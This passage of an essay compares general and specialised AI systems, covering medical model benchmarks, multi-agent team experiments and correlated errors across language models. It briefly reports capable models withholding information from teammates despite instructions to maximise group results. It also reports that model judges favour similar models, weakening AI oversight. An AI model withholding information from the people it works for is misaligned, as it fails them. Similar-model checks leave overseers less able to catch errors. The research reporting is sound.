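The case for one broad machine rests largely on what tasks have in common. Suppose each controller needs 70 units of training in skills every domain requires, such as reading manuals and interpreting sensor data, and 30 units in its own subject. Three specialists trained separately need 3 × 100 = 300 units. One machine that learns the common part once needs 70 + 3 × 30 = 160. With fifty domains, the specialists need 5,000 units and the single machine needs 1,570.

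The general machine saves money only on what the domains have in common. If they had nothing in common, both arrangements would cost the same, and if they interfered with one another, the general machine could cost more. Builders of specialised machines can also save money by training one shared base and adapting a copy for each domain. Three copies would then also cost 160 units, although each would need its own storage.

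Transfer between tasks matters most where data are scarce. A company's few hundred records of generator faults are too few to teach a model to read English, but a model that already reads English can learn from the engineers' notes. Developers may therefore need a general model to make a good specialised one. A general model also saves users from having to find the right specialised model, and it can attempt tasks for which nobody has built one.

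A specialist is often cheaper to run. If a general model costs 5 cents per scan, and a specialist costs a five-hundredth as much per scan but $50,000 to develop, the specialist pays for itself after about a million scans. A hospital group with a thousand scans a day would reach that number in under three years, while a clinic with twenty a day would take 137 years.

Some people go further and argue that a general solver would make it unnecessary to build narrow ones:

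1. There are very many problems, and each would need its own solver.
2. A general solver could handle them all, or build whatever solver was missing.
3. It would cost less to build than all the narrow solvers together.
4. So it makes sense to build the general solver first.

The third premise is an estimate, and it may be wrong for anyone who has only three problems. Building the general solver may also depend on solving some of the narrow problems first. The general solver doesn't have to be the best at everything for the argument to work, only good enough. A more serious objection is that a machine that can solve a problem may not solve it in the way its owners want.

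The argument for a general machine is strongest when nobody knows which problems will come up. If narrow solvers already covered every task on a fixed list, a general solver would not add any coverage of that list. It might still be cheaper or easier to use, and it might help with problems that weren't on the list.

### What medical models gain from specialising

Medicine has the best recent evidence, because developers have built many medical models and tested them against general ones. The most informative comparison involves MedGemma, which Google released in July 2025. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) made it by further training Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, on medical text and images. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, they compare the two with each other and with much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one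 of Google's best.

| Test | MedGemma (4 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64.1 | 52.4 | 93.9 |
| Harder exam questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 14.2 | 11.6 | 43.1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |
| Retina images | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |

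The X-ray figures are F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed findings and false alarms, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The medical model, MedGemma, beat its general counterpart on every test. It also beat the much larger Gemini on three of the four kinds of image, but did much worse on the written questions. Part of its lead on images comes from having trained on data from the same collections used for the tissue and retina tests. It had no training data from the X-ray collection, and still led there by 11 points.

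MedGemma scores better on medical tests than Gemma 3 and is nearly as broad, so Gemma 3's poor medical scores can't simply be attributed to its breadth. Sellergren and colleagues found only minor losses on tests of general ability, which suggests that most of MedGemma's gain came from adding medical training. When they trained the part of the model that processes images, medical data made up just 2% of the mixture. Measuring the effect of breadth itself would require giving two models of the same size the same medical training and teaching only one of them other subjects as well.

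The experiment suggests that a small model can learn a field well without losing much elsewhere. It also shows that a broad base can be useful. When the team adapted both models to new medical tasks, MedGemma's advantage was most noticeable with only a tenth of the available data. MedGemma is itself a generalist within medicine, and programs built only for tissue images do better on several tests of those images.

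The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of medical image. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen before. The general chatbots ChatGPT and Claude scored 72.50% and 62.08%, ahead of the medical models, and neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3. The paper attributes this to the chatbots' much larger and more varied training, which may explain their lead but can't explain why MedGemma failed to beat Gemma 3. A more likely reason is that MedGemma's extra training on X-rays, tissue, skin and retinas didn't help it judge and manage wounds.

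*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) similarly found that specialist models often did better on the types of image they had trained on, though not in every family of models. Adapting the general models slightly often changed the comparison. For rare types of image, general models were a reasonable alternative.

On written questions, size seems to matter more than speciality. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, though the larger MedGemma often came second. The models also differed in age, size and training, so the result doesn't prove that medical training is useless. According to the study, such training can also make a model lose some of its general reasoning. In an earlier test, reported in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert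 Review (CLEVER)*, a medical model with 8 billion parameters lost overall to the general model GPT-4o on open questions but scored 5 percentage points higher for factual accuracy.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Commercial products make the comparison harder. In June 2026, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature.

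Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed. A panel of AI models graded the answers to 500 questions from public tests, and twelve physicians graded the answers to 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. OpenEvidence objected that the general models had probably seen the public questions in training. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stood by their study and their disclosures.

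In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system wrote which. Each system's accuracy score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest for the quality of sources, at +38.8. On questions from HealthBench, a public test, its lead in accuracy fell to +14.1.

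OpenEvidence ran the survey for the second study and supplied the questions from its own platform. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues, who are not affiliated with the company, checked whether its existing users accounted for the result and found that non-users also preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin. The general models had web search but little guidance on how to answer doctors. GPT-5.5 may also have lost points because it usually gave the shorter answer.

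Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system therefore won on questions from people who had chosen to use it. Doctors may take different questions to each, so both results could be correct for their own task sets. This wouldn't explain why the two groups also disagreed on HealthBench, but they used different graders there.

A third comparison ended close to a tie. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish, in which each system had to gather information before deciding. The medical system Doctorina ranked the correct diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases, against 57.0% for physicians, and the general model Kimi K3 came second. Another general model, Claude Opus 5, scored narrowly higher than Doctorina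 and Kimi K3 on managing the illness. Since the patients were simulated, these scores may not carry over to a clinic.

None of the three studies measured whether patients got better. They also tested complete products, which differ in their models, search tools, sources and layout. OpenEvidence's lead could therefore come from careful engineering around its model rather than from the model's breadth, and Feng and colleagues attribute it to customisation.

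### Where specialists still win

Specialised machines have an advantage when the rules are fixed. A chess program never has to work out what the other player wants or whether the rules have changed, so it can use all its computing to search for good moves. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever.

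Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a scientific specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers greatly improved accuracy by tailoring its architecture and training to that one task. The example is less decisive than it seems, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't report how a general model with similar resources would do on the same proteins. They accept that designers will need to build in less knowledge about proteins as computers improve. They still expect a system to benefit from concentrating on proteins, which is plausible as long as computing is limited.

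Specialists also have an advantage on unusual data. Retina images and tissue samples look different from most pictures on the internet, which probably explains why a small medical model could beat Gemini on them. This advantage may not last, since a general model's developers can add the same data to its training. Text and images once needed separate, purpose-built methods, but as Goldblum and colleagues note, one architecture, the transformer, now handles both.

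Limits on cost, speed or access are a more lasting reason to specialise. The small MedGemma took one five-hundredth as much computing to run as the most expensive model in its comparison. Sellergren and colleagues recommend it when a hospital has to work offline, keep control of the model or make sure it never changes. For users without these constraints who want the best broad performance, they suggest the largest general models.

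Users can also combine specialised and general tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases.

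## Experiments on single agents and teams of agents

Developers often divide a job among a team of AI agents. The agents are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, so together they have the same range of responses as one copy.

Giving copies of a model different instructions may still help. The copies can work at the same time, one can catch another's mistakes, and an instruction can lead a model to responses that it has but rarely uses. But a team of copies contains no specialists, so experiments on copies are weak evidence about whether specialists do better than a general machine.

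Three agents that each work as long as a single agent use three times as much computing, and the single agent might have done as well with the same amount. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from extra computation, though there are important exceptions.

### One agent against four kinds of team

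*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) roughly indicates how much coordination each kind needs.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole job | 7.2 |
| Independent team | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
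| Decentralised team | Every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate | 26.1 |
| Centralised team | An orchestrator divides the job, then checks and combines the results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid team | An orchestrator directs the work, and agents also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 |

The experiments used nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three Gemini models from Google and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. All nine attempted four of the six sets of tasks, and eight attempted the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one of its models. Each model attempted each of its sets in five arrangements, for a total of 260 combinations. In the main experiments, the members of a team ran the same model and had the same tools, so they differed in their instructions but not in their abilities.

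The results depended heavily on the task. These are average success rates, in per cent, for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
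| Computer administration by typed commands | 34 | 35 | 28 |

In financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8% higher than the single agent's. This work can easily be divided among agents. One could look into regulation and news, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't get far with any.

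Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent at crafting. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

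The decentralised team did best in web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%), but it beat the single agent by only about three percentage points in each. The small differences in the last two rows of the table are unreliable, because each combination there attempted just 20 tasks. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but this combines large gains in finance with large losses in crafting, so it is a poor guide to any particular job.

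### Was the computation equal?

To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same maximum total number of reasoning steps, so the agents in a team had to share as many steps as a single agent could use alone. They also say the arrangements were matched in reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt.

The match can't have covered everything the agents wrote. The single agent and the hybrid team succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%), but the single agent had about five times as many successes per token, so the hybrid team must have used nearly five times as many tokens. By the same calculation, the centralised team used about three times as many as the single agent. Perhaps the match covered the agents' reasoning but not their messages to one another.

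If so, a shortage of total computation doesn't explain why the teams did badly at crafting, although each member may have had too little for its own part. Extra computation might explain some of the gain in finance, but probably not all of it, because the same teams also used extra tokens on the other tasks and gained little or nothing there.

### How errors spread

A mistake by one agent can create more work for the others. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much each arrangement amplified errors, relative to a value of 1 for a single agent. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

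Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%. The 17-fold error amplification measures wasted work within an attempt, not how often teams failed. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification alone did not significantly predict success, though it was associated with worse results where the single agent was already good.

Agents in independent teams left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, against 8.3% in centralised teams, and contradicted themselves in 16.8%, against 9.1%. Independent teams joined their answers together without checking them, whereas the orchestrator in a centralised team could compare answers and catch mistakes before combining them. This checking works less well if the orchestrator and the other agents tend to make the same mistakes.

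Communication also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Independent teams had none because their members never communicated. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct messages, but they were less accurate overall than centralised teams and took 60% more turns.

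### When one agent is already good enough

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. When the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually had no benefit or made the results worse. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a team can improve on it by at most ten percentage points, but the team still has to do all the work of coordinating.

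A later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and covers the same 260 combinations. It reports that the threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on the software and administration tasks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

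That caution is justified, because the decentralised team improved on the single agent in office work, where the single agent already scored 63%. A low score didn't guarantee that a team would help much either. In web research, the single agent scored only 32%, and the best team added three points. The rule also concerns a model's success at a particular task, so it doesn't imply that better models will make teams useless. People may give a better model harder tasks, where its success rate could again be below 45%.

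The researchers also built a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. However, those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks. The model predicted success rates much less accurately on a set that they had not used to build it.

### How many agents?

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

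T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents and T the number of turns. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Their own tests with up to nine agents don't fit such a firm limit, because the best team size for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was seven.

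In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on eight web development jobs, such as building an online shop. All the agents ran the same model, Kimi K2, in roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose.

Wu and colleagues call eight the optimal number of agents, but only in the sense that it minimises tokens per agent. The total number of tokens kept rising with team size. If one agent used 1,000 tokens and each of eight used 600, tokens per agent would fall by 40% while the total rose from 1,000 to 4,800. The client pays for all of them, so eight agents are worth having only if they produce a better website or finish it sooner. Wu and colleagues measured neither in their experiment on team size. They also didn't equalise computation,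 because the amount used was what they were measuring.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues did compare the quality of the work. They built a team in which a coordinator assigns jobs to agents with fixed roles and limits how much they communicate directly. The team completed 84% of the required functions on five web applications, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing system that also divides software work by role. But it used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so better organisation may not explain the whole difference.

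The comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent that the paper treats as a single agent, is more informative because average token use was almost equal. The team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took an average of 214.5 seconds, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code. Most of the extra time came from one of the five applications. The token counts for that application also look wrong, because both systems are listed at 1,174, little more than one token per line of the code they produced. With so few applications, the safest conclusion is that the two systems were about equally good.

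### A panel of doctors played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system in which one general model plays five doctors, each handling a different part of the reasoning about the same case. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

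The five doctors differ only in their instructions. They are all the same model, so they have the same medical knowledge. Under the working rule, MAI-DxO is one machine because the panel makes one choice at a time and can draw on everything the model can do.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started each case with a few sentences about the patient and had to request any other information. OpenAI's model o3 attempted the cases both alone and as the panel.

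| System | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are for medical tests and visits, not computing. The panel without a budget was 3.3 points more accurate than o3 alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its saving of about $3,100 per case was statistically significant. Combining several panels raised accuracy significantly.

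In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model working alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about it, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The panel used more computation than the model working alone, because the doctors' debate takes extra text and the most accurate version ran several panels. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost at about 15 cents per case, which is negligible for a hospital, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra computation. The instructions also differed. The researchers told the model working alone to ask questions and order tests until it could make a diagnosis, without mentioning cost or the need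 to look for contrary evidence. A single agent with that advice might have done nearly as well as the panel, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of five roles from the benefit of better instructions.

The panel improved the accuracy of the models tested by 11 percentage points on average, and weaker models generally gained more. A later study of MAI-DxO appeared in *Science* in October 2026. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the system reached 83% on complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. According to the article, the study's data show that much of the system's progress came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added to it.

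### Specialists and generalists as search programs

In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) used much simpler agents. Each was a standard program that searches for the numbers that give a mathematical function its highest value. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents worked on 30 such functions. Every group chose 32 numbers in total, so each agent in a group of eight controlled four.

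The agents differed in how many others they could "interpret", meaning how many others' numbers they could take into account. The researchers arranged these links in 18 kinds of network, from no links to links between every pair. They call agents with few links specialists and those with many links generalists.

This is an unusual meaning of "generalist". A generalist here has more information than a specialist but no more responses, like a controller that can read other controllers' dials but can't turn them. The experiment is therefore about how widely agents should share information, and is only partly relevant to breadth of skill. The smallest group had two agents, so the experiment didn't compare groups with a single agent.

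Whether specialists or generalists did better depended on how far agents could search at each step. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are for groups of eight with no links (specialists) or every possible link (generalists).

| How far each number could move in one step | Specialists: score (steps) | Generalists: score (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its range | 0.956 (11) | 0.896 (14) |
| 1% of its range | 0.937 (76) | 0.873 (59) |
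| 0.1% of its range | 0.628 (97) | 0.674 (91) |

Specialists led by 6.7% when search was wide, and generalists led by 7.3% when it was tightly limited. Meluso and colleagues explain this by the shape of each agent's problem. Within a small area, the function usually slopes smoothly, so information about the other agents helps an agent find the right direction. A larger area may have many peaks, and each extra link then adds dimensions to the agent's problem and makes it harder to search thoroughly. In the tightly limited case, many groups reached the 100-step maximum before settling, so the generalists' lead there may partly reflect faster progress.

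The explanation applies only to agents that search with some strategy. With agents that tried random changes instead, the result for wide searches reversed.

The effect of links also depended on the type of task. Groups with more links scored higher on tasks where agents had to coordinate interdependent choices, as the theory of coordination would suggest. They scored lower on negotiating tasks, where agents had competing aims. A sparse network with a few well-connected mediators suited those tasks better, perhaps because agents with many links settled on a poor compromise too early. The reported effects are large, at +1.60 standard deviations for coordinating and −0.55 for negotiating, but both figures include the effect of the task type itself, so they can't be attributed to the links alone.

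All agents in a group used the same search method, and each group had the same number of variables. Total computation was only roughly equal, because some groups needed more steps than others.

### Teams whose members differ

There is less evidence about teams whose members have different abilities. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, while decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The weaker models may have had little to add because they were smaller general models rather than specialists. In the mixtures, the strong model was more useful doing the work than directing it.

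*MoCo* (2026) is a broader comparison of 26 ways to combine different language models, including sending each question to one of them and letting them exchange text. Most of these methods beat a model working alone in 61.0% of settings on average, and the best did so by up to 25.8%. Different models can solve different problems, so some of this gain may come from wider coverage. But methods that consult several models tend to use more computation than a single model.

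### When division helped

Dividing the work among agents helped most when they could finish their parts separately and something then checked and combined the results, as in financial analysis. It helped least when each step depended on the one before. Programming often falls in between, because two programmers can work at once but may make incompatible changes to the same code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents did worse than one across more than 650 tasks. The researchers chose tasks where conflicts were likely, so the result doesn't apply to all programming.

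Dividing information between agents can lower their performance even if the agents are identical. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), models that could solve a maze alone did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves and each copy had half of the maze. Together, the two copies had the same abilities and information as the single model, so the loss came from having to communicate.

Agents also have to share what they know, and more capable models aren't always better at this. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. A small reward for sharing improved these models' results. Models that lacked the necessary skill did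 about twice as well with an explicit procedure.

A team has less to coordinate when its members' answers don't need to fit together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* that teams of language models produced more creative ideas than single agents on six problem-solving tasks. Such tasks need only one good idea, so the team can discard the rest.

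## Robustness: how each arrangement fails

A controller that can clear a blocked drain may be out of order when the drain blocks. Coverage depends on which responses a system has, while robustness also depends on how often its parts fail and whether they fail together.

Suppose each of the building's three specialists is out of order 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the general controller is also out of order 10% of the time. Each arrangement loses 0.3 of a domain on average, but the specialists usually fail one at a time, while a failure of the general controller affects all three domains at once.

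| Domains lost | Three specialists | One general machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

The general machine is a hundred times as likely to lose everything (0.1 against 0.001), but the specialists are nearly three times as likely to lose something (0.271 against 0.1). The better choice depends on the building. An office can stay open for a day without heating, so its owner should prefer the specialists. An operating theatre that has to close if heating, water or power fails would do better with the general machine.

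Real systems are rarely so clear-cut. A general machine can have a narrow flaw, such as an error in its plan of the drains, that doesn't affect the other domains. Specialists can all depend on one dispatcher. If the dispatcher fails 1% of the time and no alarm gets through without it, the specialists' chance of losing everything rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

### What makes a good backup

Specialists whose functions don't overlap can't replace one another. If the water controller crashes, the heating controller can't close the main valve. With two general controllers, either can take over the whole building if the other crashes.

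This makes a general machine a useful spare. Adding a second heating controller to the three specialists lowers the chance of losing at least one function from 27.1% to 19.8%. Adding an equally unreliable general controller instead lowers it to 2.7%, because that controller can stand in for any specialists that fail.

The advantage is smaller if we count repairs instead of machines. Three general controllers have 36 repairs in total, and so do nine specialists, three for each domain. The nine specialists lose at least one domain 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the general controllers, but they lose all three domains only one time in a billion.

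In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) borrow the term "response diversity" from ecology for variation in how members that do the same job react to a disturbance. Two heating controllers that share a power supply have no response diversity in a power cut unless one also has a battery.

A spare can take over from a machine that has stopped, but a machine that picks the wrong repair may look as if it is working. One remedy is to let three general controllers vote. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

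3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If the controllers always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and voting doesn't help. Suppose instead that they make a single shared choice in a fraction s of cases and choose independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.1s + 0.028(1 − s), which is 5.7% for s = 0.4. In this simple model, s is also the correlation between any two controllers' errors.

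### Programs by separate authors

Engineers have used this kind of redundancy for decades in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares their outputs. In the 1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed in the million tests, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time.

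If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

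In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

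Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from outvoting that one program.

That program failed about 1% of the tests, so it had roughly a 12% chance of passing the initial 200. Tests are even less informative about very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software has to be extremely reliable. To check that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run them for about a billion hours.

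### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 349 models gave to one set of multiple-choice questions and that 71 models gave to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but nearly all pairs matched more often than chance.

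The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models from different families also gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, an effect they called an "artificial hivemind". Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

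Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities models give each option, so that a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

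They also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a test with known answers (51% against 41%). A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first if the two make similar mistakes.

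### What another opinion is worth

The hope that many voters will be more reliable than one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and they vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven families fall short of this. If k voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

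k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result, that the error rate of a growing group of correlated models need not approach zero.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Each question was about how one sentence relates to another, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

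The error correlations between pairs of controllers don't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose three controllers are each wrong 10% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.4, so any two are wrong together 4.6% of the time. If the third is always wrong when the other two are, the majority is wrong 4.6% of the time. But if all three are never wrong at once, the three pairs fail on different faults, and the majority is wrong 3 × 4.6% = 13.8% of the time, which is more often than a single controller.

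Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and recommends directly measuring how often all the models fail on the same question, since no method that picks one of their answers can then answer that question correctly. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and some of those may be marking errors, because automatic marking could reject a correct answer from every model if it was in an unexpected form.

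A group may also fail to select the right answer even when one of its members gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

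### Do more capable models err more alike?

Two studies, one by Kim, Garg and colleagues and the other by Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the first study, this was true even of models with different makers and architectures.

Part of this trend has innocent explanations. Weak models often guess, which spreads their wrong answers over all the options, while a strong model may go wrong only where one wrong option is especially plausible. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, strong models will also tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

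In programming, however, greater capability doesn't always make models' errors more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that the stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, while the weaker models shared simple errors that the stronger ones avoided. Even so, the stronger models' failures were far from independent.

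More similar errors also don't have to mean more shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. Two models that are wrong 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.2 are both wrong 13.2% of the time. Two better models, wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong only 5.5% of the time. The better pair is safer overall, but each model is a weaker check on the other, since it is right on 45% of the other's errors instead of 56%.

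The same formula explains why choosing models from different families may achieve little, since a less similar model is a poor partner if it makes more errors of its own. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

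### A collective built on one base model

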